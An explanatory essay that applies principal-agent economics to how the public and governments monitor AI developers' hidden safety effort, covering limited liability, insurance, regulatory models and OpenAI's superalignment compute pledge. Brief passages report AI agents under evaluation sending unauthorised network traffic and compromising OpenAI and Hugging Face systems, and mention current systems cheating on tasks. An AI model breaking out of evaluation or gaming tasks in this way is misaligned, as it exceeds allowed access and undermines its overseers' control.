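# Principal-agent problems in monitoring AI developers' safety effort

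## Who is monitoring whom, and what can they not see?

A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, who knows more about the work and has reasons to do it differently from how the principal would like. Economists developed the idea to describe employers and workers, insurers and policyholders, and shareholders and managers. It also applies to the public and the companies that build the most capable AI systems. The public will bear much of the harm if these companies take too little care, but it has few ways to find out how much care they take.

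When a driver takes her car to a mechanic because the brakes are grinding, she is the principal and he is the agent. He takes the wheel off, sees what is wrong and recommends new discs. She has not seen what he saw, so she cannot tell whether she needs the discs or check whether he is using what he knows for her benefit. This problem is called hidden information. He then does the repair out of her sight and decides how careful to be, which creates a second problem called hidden action, or moral hazard. The economist Kenneth Arrow distinguished the two problems by the names hidden information and hidden action in *The Economics of Agency* (1984).

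Arrow added the condition that luck must play some part in the result. If brakes failed whenever a mechanic had been careless, and only then, the driver could judge his effort by whether they failed. But a sloppy repair may hold for years, and a careful one may fail because of a faulty part, so she can learn little about his effort from a safe drive home. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) remark in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* that the customer still worries after the repair is done.

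Now suppose a friend who knows cars looks underneath and finds a loose bolt. The driver can make the mechanic pay only if she can prove to a court that the bolt was loose when the car left his garage. Without that proof, the fact is known but not verifiable, meaning that no third party can check it well enough to base a reward or penalty on it. According to *Unit 10 Market successes and failures* in the economics textbook CORE Econ, the parties to a contract cannot write a term about something that one of them cannot observe or that a court cannot verify.

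### The developer as agent

The principal is the public, or a government acting for it, and the agent is an AI developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The hidden action is the developer's safety effort, meaning the money, computing power and staff time it spends, and the delays it accepts, to reduce the risks of its systems. The hidden information is what its staff learn in the process. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment written for policymakers, developers know, for example, what data they trained a system on, what safety problems came up during development and how the system did on internal tests, and they keep much of this to themselves.

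Part of the safety effort goes into alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that in practice this mostly means making them behave as intended, because scientists still know little about what goals, if any, the systems have. Automated alignment is the use of AI systems to do alignment research.

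A company can be the agent of people who never hired it if its unseen choices affect their welfare. Arrow accepted this usage, although he found it odd. In his account, a careless driver is the agent of the person he runs into, and a polluter whose conduct nobody can fully monitor is the agent of society. *Disinformation, Stochastic Harm, and Costly Effort* (2021) applied this reasoning to technology companies before the current generation of AI systems existed. It treated social media platforms as the agents because only they had the expertise, models and data to catch disinformation quickly.

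A separate literature treats the AI system as the agent. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* examined whether economists' models shed light on scenarios where AI systems act against the people who rely on them. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) drew on the law and economics of agency for systems that carry out tasks for users, and *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) did the same for groups of AI systems that work together. In what follows, the agent is the company, and AI systems come in only as the last party to which the company's own people delegate.

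### The chain of delegation

The public relies on its government to monitor AI laboratories. The government increasingly relies on auditors, who rely on what company leaders let them see. Those leaders rely on their safety staff, who now hand part of their research to AI systems.

Voters cannot see what officials learn from AI companies or how hard the officials press them. CORE Econ's *Unit 10 Government as economic actor* treats citizens as principals and elected leaders as agents, and says that leaders prefer projects whose benefits voters will notice before the next election. It is hard for voters to notice that a disaster was prevented. Donors also get more access to officials. In an experiment the unit describes, callers asked 191 members of the US Congress for a meeting. All the callers had donated to the member's campaign, but only some said so. Those who did got to see the member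 or the chief of staff 12.5% of the time, compared with 2.4% for those who described themselves only as residents of the district. AI developers and their investors can spend far more on access than most voters can.

Governments may also want speed for its own sake. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that they regulate companies they depend on for their own operations and, in some cases, for investments and taxes. In the United States, President Trump has set up a Super Intelligence Force and said that it would keep the country dominant in AI. The federal body that tests AI models, a division of the Commerce Department known as CAISSI, has $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart has. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, so the public cannot read what its testers find. In *Staff at U.S. Center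 for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House*, the Associated Press (2026) cited two anonymous former officials who said that the division's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften the findings to suit the industry, while others think that closeness to the president could bring the division more prominence and perhaps more money.

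A government that wants to inspect a company may not know which systems to examine. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) considers systems that a developer uses in-house and never releases. Regulators cannot independently establish which of these exist, what they can do or how the company uses them. Whether a law covers a company can also depend on facts, such as the computing power it used for training, that officials may be able to demand only from companies the law already covers.

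An auditor can fill some of the gap. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines such an audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, with deep and secure access to non-public information. But the government then has to trust the auditor. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies agreed to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, but they did not name a common government-appointed auditor or settle on a single method of testing (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). Officials therefore cannot easily tell how thorough an auditor was, or what it agreed not to examine.

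Auditors have their own interests, above all in being invited back. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has openly said that it has a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies, because they let it work with unreleased models and use their products without paying for all the computing power. It takes no other payment from them. NPR reported this in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, and also found that no standard governs what evaluators include in their reports or leave out.

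An auditor, in turn, sees what company leaders choose to show. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers have substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that draws on non-public material. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI that it would have five business days to examine the Astra model before its public release, but it got four. Under the voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, 20 or more are often necessary. In November OpenAI announced deeper access for four outside organisations, some of whose researchers will work inside the company, as ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But a company can still limit such access, and its leaders have reasons to do so, since an unwelcome finding can delay a release or invite a lawsuit. California has already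 sued OpenAI, alleging that its culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The court has yet to test that allegation.

Company leaders do not see everything either. A chief executive can count the researchers and chips assigned to safety, but it is much harder to tell whether a line of research is any good or whether a tester stopped at the first clean result. Warnings can also fail to reach senior leaders. In May 2026, engineers at OpenAI noticed unauthorised network traffic from AI agents under evaluation, but they understood its wider significance only through an audit in July. By then, Rosenbacke and colleagues recount, the agents had compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

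In that case, perhaps nobody concealed anything. In others, leaders and staff have different interests. A researcher whose promotion depends on a launch has a reason to keep quiet about problems that could delay it. A researcher may also want far more caution than her employer does. Evan Hubinger, who leads the stress-testing of alignment at Anthropic, has put the risk that AI kills all humans within a decade above ten per cent, and has said that his company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. An executive with a launch date and a researcher with that estimate will weigh a month's delay differently.

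At the bottom of the chain, safety staff delegate to AI systems that may not pursue what the staff intended, and the staff cannot check every step these systems take. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023) predicted a similar situation in banking, where supervisors and banks would each become principals of their own AI, and warned that such systems can take more hidden actions. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI evaluation, told the Associated Press that an AI agent may book the right flight and still make a serious mistake while doing so. Checking only the booking would miss that mistake.

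Suppose a voter asks whether AI systems are doing useful alignment research. The answer starts as a system's output. A researcher interprets it, an executive decides whether to disclose it, an auditor may examine it, and an official may publish it. An early error will reach the voter unless someone later in the chain can catch it independently.

### Investment, progress and danger

Outsiders do not know how much an AI developer invests in safety, how well its safety work is going, or how dangerous its systems are. In public debate, people often use one of these as a stand-in for another.

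Investment is the simplest case. A company knows, or could find out, how much money, computing power and staff time it spends on safety, though delay is harder to measure. If the public does not know, that is mainly because the company has not disclosed this information or has disclosed it in a form that nobody can check.

Progress is different because the developer cannot fully observe it either. Its researchers know which experiments failed and which results they distrust, and outsiders do not. But even the researchers cannot be sure in advance whether a technique that passes every test on today's systems will work on a more capable one.

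How dangerous an AI system is depends on what it can do, who uses it, what safeguards surround it and how it behaves in situations nobody has tried. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure test results mean much outside the test setting. He did not conclude that testing is useless, and he thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that when current systems cheat on a task, they are not doing so to pursue a long-term goal.

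Investment in safety, progress on safety and the danger a developer's systems pose can easily change independently of one another. A mechanic may spend ten hours on the brakes without improving them, or fix them perfectly on a car with bald tyres. Similarly, a developer could double its safety budget and spend the increase on methods that do not work. A small company might spend almost nothing on safety and pose little danger because its systems are too weak to do much harm. Danger can grow even while investment and progress both increase, if the systems' abilities grow faster.

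The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes gaps in scientific understanding from gaps that exist because developers have information that others lack. Disclosure alone closes only the second kind. A government that forced companies to disclose their records could learn most of what there is to know about investment, but it would get only the developer's best judgement about progress and danger, which is useful but may be wrong.

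### Where the case departs from the textbook

In the standard model, the principal announces, before the agent acts, what she will pay for each result she might observe. CORE Econ lists an employer's tools as a wage high enough that the worker fears losing it, some monitoring, and the threat of replacement. The public has at best a weak version of each. It pays the developer no fee for safety that it could withhold, it sees little, and it cannot dismiss the company. The driver can at least take her car elsewhere, but someone who has never used a developer's products may still suffer from its accidents. Regulation and liability for harm have to provide the incentive that the fee provides in the model.

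The investors and customers who pay the developer are also principals. Economists call it common agency when several principals want different things from one agent. Customers care about safety where a failure would hurt them, as when an AI agent deletes their files, but they have less reason to pay for protecting strangers. Investors lose money when a product is delayed. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information, a news outlet, that Anthropic entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, much of it committed years ahead. A company with obligations on that scale will bear the financial cost of postponing a product immediately, while the benefit goes mostly to people who have no contract with it.

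Developers have their own reasons to care about safety, since their leaders and staff would suffer in a catastrophe along with everyone else. Brundage and colleagues grant that many developers invest substantially in safety, and in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the industry to slow the pace at which it improves its most advanced systems. Arrow noted that although doctors' fees do not depend on whether the patient recovers, ethics and reputation do much to keep doctors diligent. AI researchers have reputations too, though no licensing body can bar them from practising. But even a company that sincerely wants more caution may end up with less than it thinks wise, because it cannot make its rivals slow down too.

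Finally, ordinary monitoring relies heavily on repetition. A driver learns that a garage is bad from a bad repair, and an insurer raises the premium after a claim. This works only if people survive the failures they learn from. Some failures of advanced AI might be irreversible, and Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that control over irreversible decisions means being able to prevent them beforehand. A good record offers little reassurance either. A scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly examined the summer's OpenAI incident and warned that stopping it offers no assurance that people could keep control of more capable systems. The public would have to judge a developer's safety effort before any accident had tested it.

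## Why does unseen effort fall short, and can penalties for harm correct it?

The law has long dealt with unseen carelessness by making the careless party pay for the harm afterward. If a mechanic knows that he will bear the full cost of a crash, the driver does not need to watch him work. Likewise, if AI developers knew they would bear the full cost of any harm they caused, the public could let them decide how much safety work to do. Whether they would bear it depends largely on how much they can pay.

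### The hidden-action model

Let e be the developer's safety effort and c(e) its cost. The probability of a disaster, p(e), falls as effort rises, though each additional unit usually helps less than the one before. A disaster does harm worth H to society, but the developer loses at most L, because under limited liability a company cannot lose more than it owns.

Society bears both the cost of the effort and the risk of the harm, so it wants the level of effort that makes c(e) + p(e)H as small as possible. It should go on adding effort until one more unit would cost as much as the harm that unit can be expected to prevent:

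c′(e) = −p′(e)H

Here c′(e) is the marginal cost, meaning the cost of one more unit of effort, and −p′(e) is the amount by which that unit lowers the probability of disaster. The developer does the same sum with its own losses in place of society's, and stops where

c′(e) = −p′(e)L

If L equals H, the two conditions are identical, and the developer does the right amount of safety work even if nobody monitors it. If L is smaller, it does too little.

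In an invented example, extra effort would cost $3 billion and cut the chance of a $20 trillion disaster from 0.2% to 0.1%. That reduction is worth $20 billion to society (0.1% of $20 trillion). But a company worth $1 trillion can lose only $1 trillion, so the reduction is worth just $1 billion to it, and it declines to make the effort. It would do so only if it stood to lose at least $3 trillion.

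Such a company would still do some safety work. Suppose it can spend any amount, the chance of disaster starts at 1%, and every $1 billion halves the remaining chance. The company would then spend about $2.8 billion, lowering the chance to about 0.14%. Society would want it to spend about $7.1 billion, lowering the chance to about 0.007%. So the company spends roughly two-fifths of the right amount but leaves the risk 20 times as high as it should be.

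The limit on what a company can lose matters this much only because its effort is hidden. If a government could verify that the company had skipped the $3 billion of safety work, it could fine the company for that alone. Any certain fine above $2 billion would persuade the company to do the work, and the company could easily pay it. A government that sees nothing until the disaster has to attach the whole penalty to an event that will probably never happen. It would need to threaten an extra loss of $2 trillion to have the same effect as a certain fine of $2 billion.

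In practice, a developer may expect to lose even less than L. If courts would trace the harm to the developer only half the time, the effort is worth $500 million to it instead of $1 billion. The developer may also hope that the government will rescue it.

### Why a clean record is weak evidence

*Moral Hazard and Observability* (Holmström, 1979) shows that when a principal cannot see effort, pay should depend on a measure if and only if it adds something to what the other measures already reveal about effort. Economists call this the informativeness principle. An observation should affect pay according to how much more likely it is when the agent has worked hard than when he has not. For example, a mechanic should not lose pay because a tree falls on a car he repaired, since trees fall on well-repaired and badly repaired cars alike. He should lose pay if someone finds a loose bolt, even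 if the car did not crash.

Rare disasters do badly by this standard. If the trillion-dollar company's yearly chance of disaster is 0.2% without the extra effort and 0.1% with it, a careful company has a 99% chance of getting through ten years without a disaster, and a careless one has a 98% chance. An observer who initially thought the company equally likely to be careful or careless should, after ten quiet years, put the chance that it is careful at 50.25%. It would take about 690 quiet years for the odds that it is careful to reach two to one. Even a disaster would not prove the company careless, because disasters are only twice as likely at a careless company. A careful company that had one might truthfully blame bad luck.

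Holmström's principle implies that the public should also want to see near misses, incident logs, test results and anything else that tends to differ between careful and careless developers. But he assumed that both parties could observe such measures and write them into a contract. Developers control most of this evidence themselves, and rewarding a proxy for effort can distort their behavior.

### What limited liability and risk aversion do

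Hidden effort does not always cause a loss. *A Principal-Agent Model for Ethical AI* (Yoo and Giannetti, 2024) applies a textbook model to a user who engages a developer to align an AI system with ethical goals. The developer chooses between high and low effort, and the user sees only the results. High effort costs the developer more but makes good results more likely. In this model, if the developer is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares about its average gain and not about how much the gain varies, the user can get exactly the effort she would have ordered if she had been able to watch.

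The user lets the developer keep the whole value of the result, π, in return for a fixed sum, α, so the developer receives π − α. Because α is the same whatever the developer does, any gain or loss from its level of care falls entirely on the developer. The user sets α at the highest level the developer will accept, and ends up as well off as if she could observe the developer's effort.

A taxi driver who rents his cab for a fixed daily fee has a similar arrangement. He keeps every fare, so the owner does not need to check how hard he works. But if he wrecks the cab and has no savings, the owner bears the loss. Yoo and Giannetti's result depends on setting no limit on what the developer can lose. With a limit, the developer keeps all the gains from a risky decision but bears only part of the losses, as in the $20 trillion example.

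Risk aversion can also cause a loss. A risk-averse developer would accept a lower average gain to avoid uncertainty. If the user could see its effort, she would pay the developer a fixed amount for doing the work and bear the risk herself. But a fixed amount gives the developer no reason to make an effort she can't see, so its pay has to vary with the results. Because the results depend partly on luck, the developer will want extra money for bearing the risk, and the user has to pay more or settle for less effort.

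Economists usually treat large companies as roughly risk-neutral, since their shareholders can spread their money over many investments. Limited liability is therefore probably the bigger problem for an AI developer. Risk aversion matters more for individuals inside the company, such as an engineer who could lose her bonus over an incident she could not have prevented.

### Judgment-proof companies and insurance

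Someone is judgment-proof if they cannot pay the damages a court might order. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Steven Shavell showed that such people take too little care and engage too much in risky activities. They also have less reason to buy liability insurance, since much of the premium would cover damages they could not have paid anyway.

Shavell found the problem to be milder under a negligence rule, where an injurer pays only if he took less care than the law requires. If the law required the $3 billion of safety work, the company would escape all liability by doing it. It would save its full expected liability of 0.2% of $1 trillion, or $2 billion, instead of the $1 billion it saves when it has to pay for any disaster. That is still less than the work costs, but if the chance of disaster without the work were 0.4%, the company would save $4 billion and would comply. But a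 court can apply this rule only if it can establish afterwards how much care the company took.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews what economists have since learned about this problem and applies it to the most advanced AI developers. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and so has a professional interest in the subject, although the company did not fund the research. According to the studies of environmental damage that Trout cites, companies that could not pay for the harm they might do took less care, and compulsory insurance could help.

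The possibility of bankruptcy also has an effect in the other direction, because it makes safety spending cost the owners slightly less than it seems to. If the company goes bankrupt, they would have lost that money anyway. This hardly matters for rare disasters. In the $20 trillion example, it lowers the cost of the $3 billion of effort by about $3 million.

In principle, insurance could supply the missing incentive. An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster charges for the risk in advance, and charges less if its client is careful. If an insurer could cover the entire $20 trillion and see the company's effort, that effort would reduce the company's premium by about $20 billion, so the company would be willing to spend $3 billion on it. The company would not buy such a policy voluntarily, so the government would have to require it to.

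But no insurer could sell this policy. Trout estimates that commercial insurers can cover a single company for at most $20 billion. With that much cover, the extra effort would cut the premium by only $20 million. Property and casualty insurers in the United States have a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion, which is the capital they hold beyond what they owe. Even if they staked all of it on this one company, adding the company's own $1 trillion would bring the total to only about $2.1 trillion, well short of the necessary $3 trillion.

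Trout nevertheless finds little sign that the major developers are judgment-proof, but this is judged by whether they could pay $20 billion, the most that insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. OpenAI, valued at $300 billion in March 2025, might have had to raise more money from investors. Several smaller companies probably could not pay, and Trout expects insurance to make more difference to them. None of these companies could pay for a $20 trillion disaster.

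An insurer has its own hidden-action problem, since an insured client has less to lose. It can respond by inspecting the client, making the client bear part of each loss, or refusing to pay after gross negligence. Insurers have sometimes done this well. Car insurers, for example, funded an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars protect people in a crash. At other times insurers have charged too little to win business, or encouraged clients to treat safety requirements as a formality and hide information.

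Trout thinks that insurance could still help with AI, mainly for reasons other than judgment-proofness. A developer pays for safety research up front while its rivals share the benefits, and a serious accident at one company could ruin the whole industry's reputation. An insurer that covered several developers would gain from research that made all of them safer. Policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, so there is little cover for an AI catastrophe. Trout proposes that governments require developers to carry such cover, preferably from a specialised insurer they own jointly, and forbid a developer to meet the requirement through an insurer it owns alone.

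For disasters too large for any insurer, Trout has suggested that the government charge the premium itself, in effect a tax on risk. In the example, the company would owe 0.2% of $20 trillion, or $40 billion, without the extra effort, and $20 billion with it. The government would collect the money before anything went wrong, so limited liability would not shield the company. But to set the right charge, the government would need to know how likely a disaster was, which would require seeing the company's effort or having some other good measure of the risk.

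### What AI models assume the regulator can see

Several researchers have modeled AI regulation specifically. In all of their models, the regulator can observe something about safety, and the conclusions change if it cannot.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) considers the provider of a general-purpose AI model and a downstream firm that adapts it for a particular use. The regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for one or both companies. The companies then agree how to share the revenue, the provider invests in safety, and the downstream firm adds more. Customers pay more for a safer product, and each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds.

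In a simple case where the provider and the downstream firm split revenue evenly, each adds 0.25 units of safety without regulation, and the product reaches 0.5. Now suppose the regulator imposes a minimum of 0.49 on the downstream firm only. This minimum lowers safety even though it is below the existing level, because the provider knows the downstream firm must reach 0.49 even without its help, and so invests nothing. The downstream firm accepts providing all the safety itself because it still makes a tiny profit. Safety falls to 0.49, while the provider earns more than before.

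Laufer and colleagues prove that in this simple version of the model, some weak standard on the downstream firm will backfire however the companies split the revenue, as long as each gets a share. But if standards require the provider to reach 0.5 and the downstream firm to reach 1, safety doubles and both earn more than they did without regulation. Even without regulation, each wanted the other to invest more, but neither could rely on the other's promise to do so.

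These results assume that nobody can evade a standard, so the regulator in effect observes safety. If it could not observe safety, the promises would become worthless again. Worse, the provider might trust the rule and stop investing while the downstream firm secretly ignored it and added only its usual 0.25. The product would then be half as safe as it would have been with no regulation.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) found no such backfiring in a model with one provider and several downstream firms that compete for customers. The firms might be travel agencies that use the provider's chatbot. An agency suffers if the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancellation, so each agency has a reason to make its chatbot safer. Competition generally leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. The provider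 may invest too little because it has to bargain over its fees and receives only part of what its safety work is worth to the agencies.

When Tsoy adds a minimum standard, for the provider or for the agencies, total investment in safety never falls and may rise. A very strict standard can drive the provider out of the market. Neither industry profit nor Tsoy's main measure of welfare directly counts the harm that accidents do to consumers, so we can't conclude that competition makes the agencies safer than society should want.

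Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risks. If the regulator could not observe investment in safety, the standards would fail, but it could still fine companies for accidents. Fines can work when accidents are small and frequent. Suppose a carelessly built chatbot gives harmful advice in 0.2% of conversations and a carefully built one in 0.1%. Over 100,000 conversations, the first will give about 200 harmful answers and the second about 100, so the regulator can easily tell them apart. If the same percentages were yearly chances of disaster, the regulator would need centuries to tell them apart. Fines for bad advice can also stay far below what a large company can pay.

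For larger and less certain harms, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) examines a developer that hides how dangerous it believes its system to be, rather than how much effort it makes. If the developer and society agreed about the risks, a tax equal to the harm done would lead the developer to make the right decisions. But a developer that is more optimistic than society does not expect to pay much tax, so it releases its system too readily, even without limited liability. No penalty for harm will deter a developer that is certain its system is harmless.

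The government could instead tax the expected harm in advance and correct for the developer's optimism. But it would have to know what the developer really believes to set the correction, and the developer could lower its tax by pretending to be more worried than it is.

Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose a two-stage policy. The regulator first decides whether to allow the release or require a trial, and sets how many people may take part. A larger trial is more likely to reveal the harm but exposes more people to it. After the trial, the regulator either permits a full release or makes the developer withdraw the system. In the model, no policy is better for society than this one, and the regulator never needs to know what the developer thinks. More than 50 financial regulators already allow companies to test new products on limited groups of customers.

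In an earlier version of the paper, which dealt with limited liability, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) let the developer choose how novel its system would be, with more novelty bringing more uncertainty about harm. Making the developer pay for all the harm was enough to produce the best outcome, but not if the law limited the payment to the developer's revenue. A limited penalty combined with compulsory testing came close to the best outcome, because the limit matters most when a developer releases a system without knowing what harm it will do. Once a trial has revealed that paying for the harm would use up all the revenue, the developer gains nothing by releasing the system.

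In both versions, the regulator sees the trial's results, and how much it learns from them depends at most on how many people take part. In reality it also depends on how hard the testers look, which is another form of hidden effort. A developer that wants approval could give the testers too little time or ask them easy questions, and the regulator would see the same clean result as from a thorough trial of a safe system. The models also assume that a small trial can do only limited harm, but the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July were still under evaluation.

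### Developers who care about safety

Many people at AI companies would say they do not need monitoring because they care about safety and their reputations. Some have turned down easier careers to work on safety. A model in which the developer counts only its own losses leaves out these motives.

Suppose the people who run the company count a fraction w of the harm to society, H, as if it were their own loss. They will then behave as though they stood to lose L + wH, where L is the company's own loss. In the $20 trillion example, w needs to be only a tenth for the company to do the extra safety work, because $2 trillion of the harm plus the company's own $1 trillion makes up the necessary $3 trillion. Anyone who predicts a developer's conduct from its balance sheet alone may therefore be much too pessimistic.

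A developer must be more concerned about the harm to make a greater effort to prevent it. If the same reduction in risk cost $10 billion, society should still want it, but w would have to be 45%. The staff's fear for their own lives would not add much. If the disaster would kill all 5,000 of them and each valued their own life at $10 million, that would add $50 billion to what the company stands to lose, compared with a shortfall of $2 trillion. In the models of Guerreiro and colleagues, the developer also suffers from the harm, as one household among many, but still releases systems that society would hold back.

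Even people who care a great deal about safety can put in too little effort if they underestimate its benefits. An executive who thinks extra effort would cut the risk by 0.01 percentage points, when the true figure is 0.1, will see only a tenth of its value. Trout expects overconfidence to be common in a young industry full of start-ups, and cites extensive sociological research finding that managers often resisted spending on safety when it conflicted with profits. Managers usually hold a post for only a few years, so they will probably have moved on before a rare disaster happens.

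Reputation changes the model less than concern for others does, because a company's worth already includes its reputation. Losing that reputation is therefore part of L and doesn't make L larger. Reputation does help with smaller failures, which customers see and remember. In the research that Trout reviews, it could partly make up for customers' ignorance of how safe a product was, but less so as competition increased. A company that values its reputation also has a reason not to disclose its near misses, which are among the best evidence of effort that outsiders could have.

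Penalties may even make conscientious people less careful. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini's *A Fine Is a Price* (2000) describes day-care centres in Israel that began to fine parents for collecting their children late. More parents came late, apparently because they now saw extra time as something they could buy, and the lateness continued after the centres dropped the fine. A legal minimum for safety work might similarly lead researchers who had been doing more out of conviction to do less. But small fines for parents are very different from the regulation of AI companies, so the study is a reason to design penalties carefully and only a weak reason to do without them.

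A more serious difficulty is that outsiders cannot see w any better than they can see effort. A developer that cares about the public and one that does not can publish the same statements of concern. If the caring developer delays a product to do more safety work and the other does not, the other may win the customers. The public could safely leave developers unwatched only if every company able to cause a disaster cared enough to prevent it, which the public cannot check.

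## How much do developers invest in safety, and can the figures be trusted?

Computing power should be one of the easiest parts of a developer's safety effort to check. Chips are expensive, so companies keep records of who uses them and for how long. If outsiders can't find out how much computing power a company gives to safety, they will probably do no better with parts of the effort that are harder to measure. OpenAI promised a specific amount in 2023, and more than three years later the public still does not know how much the company has delivered.

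### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI announced a team that would try to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem. Compute means computing power.

OpenAI's pledge was for a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, and it came without a timetable. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites a person familiar with the team who said OpenAI never explained how to calculate the amount. It could have meant 20% each year for four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first with most of the total in the fourth year.

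These readings imply very different amounts of compute. Suppose the chips OpenAI had secured in July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year, and its capacity then doubled every year. It would have 1,500 units to use over four years. A fifth of everything would give superalignment 300 units. Twenty percent of the 2023 chips each year would give it 80 units, or about 5% of the total, and 5% of those chips each year would give it 20 units, or 1.3%.

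OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it had never received anything close to 20% of the 2023 chips. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter and let researchers ask for more in between, but its leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote after resigning that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power. Most of Kahn's sources thought the problem had grown worse after Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, but one said it had existed from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

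According to a summary by Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team had received only about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the oldest hardware. This figure is hard to compare with the pledge, because 1% of the chips OpenAI had in July 2023 is fewer than 1% of the chips it had a year later.

OpenAI has since described the promise more broadly. In *Letter to OpenAI* (2024), from the office of Senator Brian Schatz, five senators asked whether the company would honor its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research. Their question already left out the cut-off date and the word "superintelligence". OpenAI answered that it would keep its promise to give 20% to safety-related research over multiple years, BNN Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024). Altman then wrote that the 20% was for "safety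 efforts across the entire company", in a post quoted in NDTV's article of the same title.

OpenAI has a point, because it did say in the 2023 announcement that it expected many teams to contribute. But they were to contribute to aligning superintelligence, and OpenAI described the new team's work as an addition to its existing work to make products like ChatGPT safer. If that product work now counts toward the 20%, OpenAI could meet much of the pledge with work it would have done anyway.

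OpenAI's staff could have counted the chip-hours, but outsiders could not, because OpenAI had not published how many chips it had secured, which projects qualified or when the computing power was due. Outsiders also had no right to see its records, and the pledge set no penalty for missing the target. The people who knew had strong reasons to keep quiet. Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs or their shares, and OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements that let it take back their shares if they criticized it.

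OpenAI also benefited from the pledge before it had to supply the chips. The announcement doubled as a recruitment notice, so OpenAI could attract researchers and goodwill immediately. The team later had to compete for chips each quarter with projects that could earn money. On the most generous reading, OpenAI has not broken the pledge, because the four years run until July 2027. In the example above, it could still deliver the smallest version of the promise with 2.5% of its fourth-year capacity.

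### Counting from outside

When companies do not publish what they spend on safety, outsiders have to work from what they can see, such as published research. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, and used a language model to judge from each title whether the work was about safety. It estimated that safety's share of research was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and falling steadily at Anthropic, although Anthropic has the strongest reputation for safety of the three.

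Anthropic's safety share could have fallen without any cut to its safety work. If a company publishes ten safety posts and ten others one year, then ten safety posts and forty others the next, its safety share drops from 50% to 20% while its safety research stays the same. The author suspects that something like this may have happened at Anthropic as its products attracted more attention. The numbers are also small. OpenAI's 59 posts cover ten years, or about six a year, so in a typical year a single post moves its share by 17 percentage points. The author also warns that blog posts and indexed papers are different kinds of publication. The count also gives a weekend's experiment the same weight as a year's work by twenty people, and it omits unpublished work.

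Headcount is a closer measure of effort. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports an estimate by Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm that searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Glass.ai found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, slightly over 3% of the companies' more than 11,000 employees. It interpreted safety generously, including temporary fellows and people who look for flaws in return for a reward. But it could easily have missed employees whose profiles give little detail about their work, or engineers who spend a third of their time on safety.

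OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimate was too low. Anthropic said its figure of 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose job is to reduce the risks of advanced AI. None of the three offered another figure. Economists would normally take that as a bad sign, because a company with an impressive figure has good reason to publish it. That inference is weaker here, because a company that published an honest count could look worse than a rival that defined safety work more loosely. Still, even if Glass.ai had missed half the safety staff, the true share would be under 7%.

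Job postings are another possible measure, since a researcher can collect them from company websites every week and sort them by title. But they only show how many people a company says it wants to hire, and a team that keeps losing people may advertise more jobs than a stable one. OpenAI's postings in July 2023 would have suggested a strong commitment to superalignment, but the company disbanded its superalignment team in May 2024.

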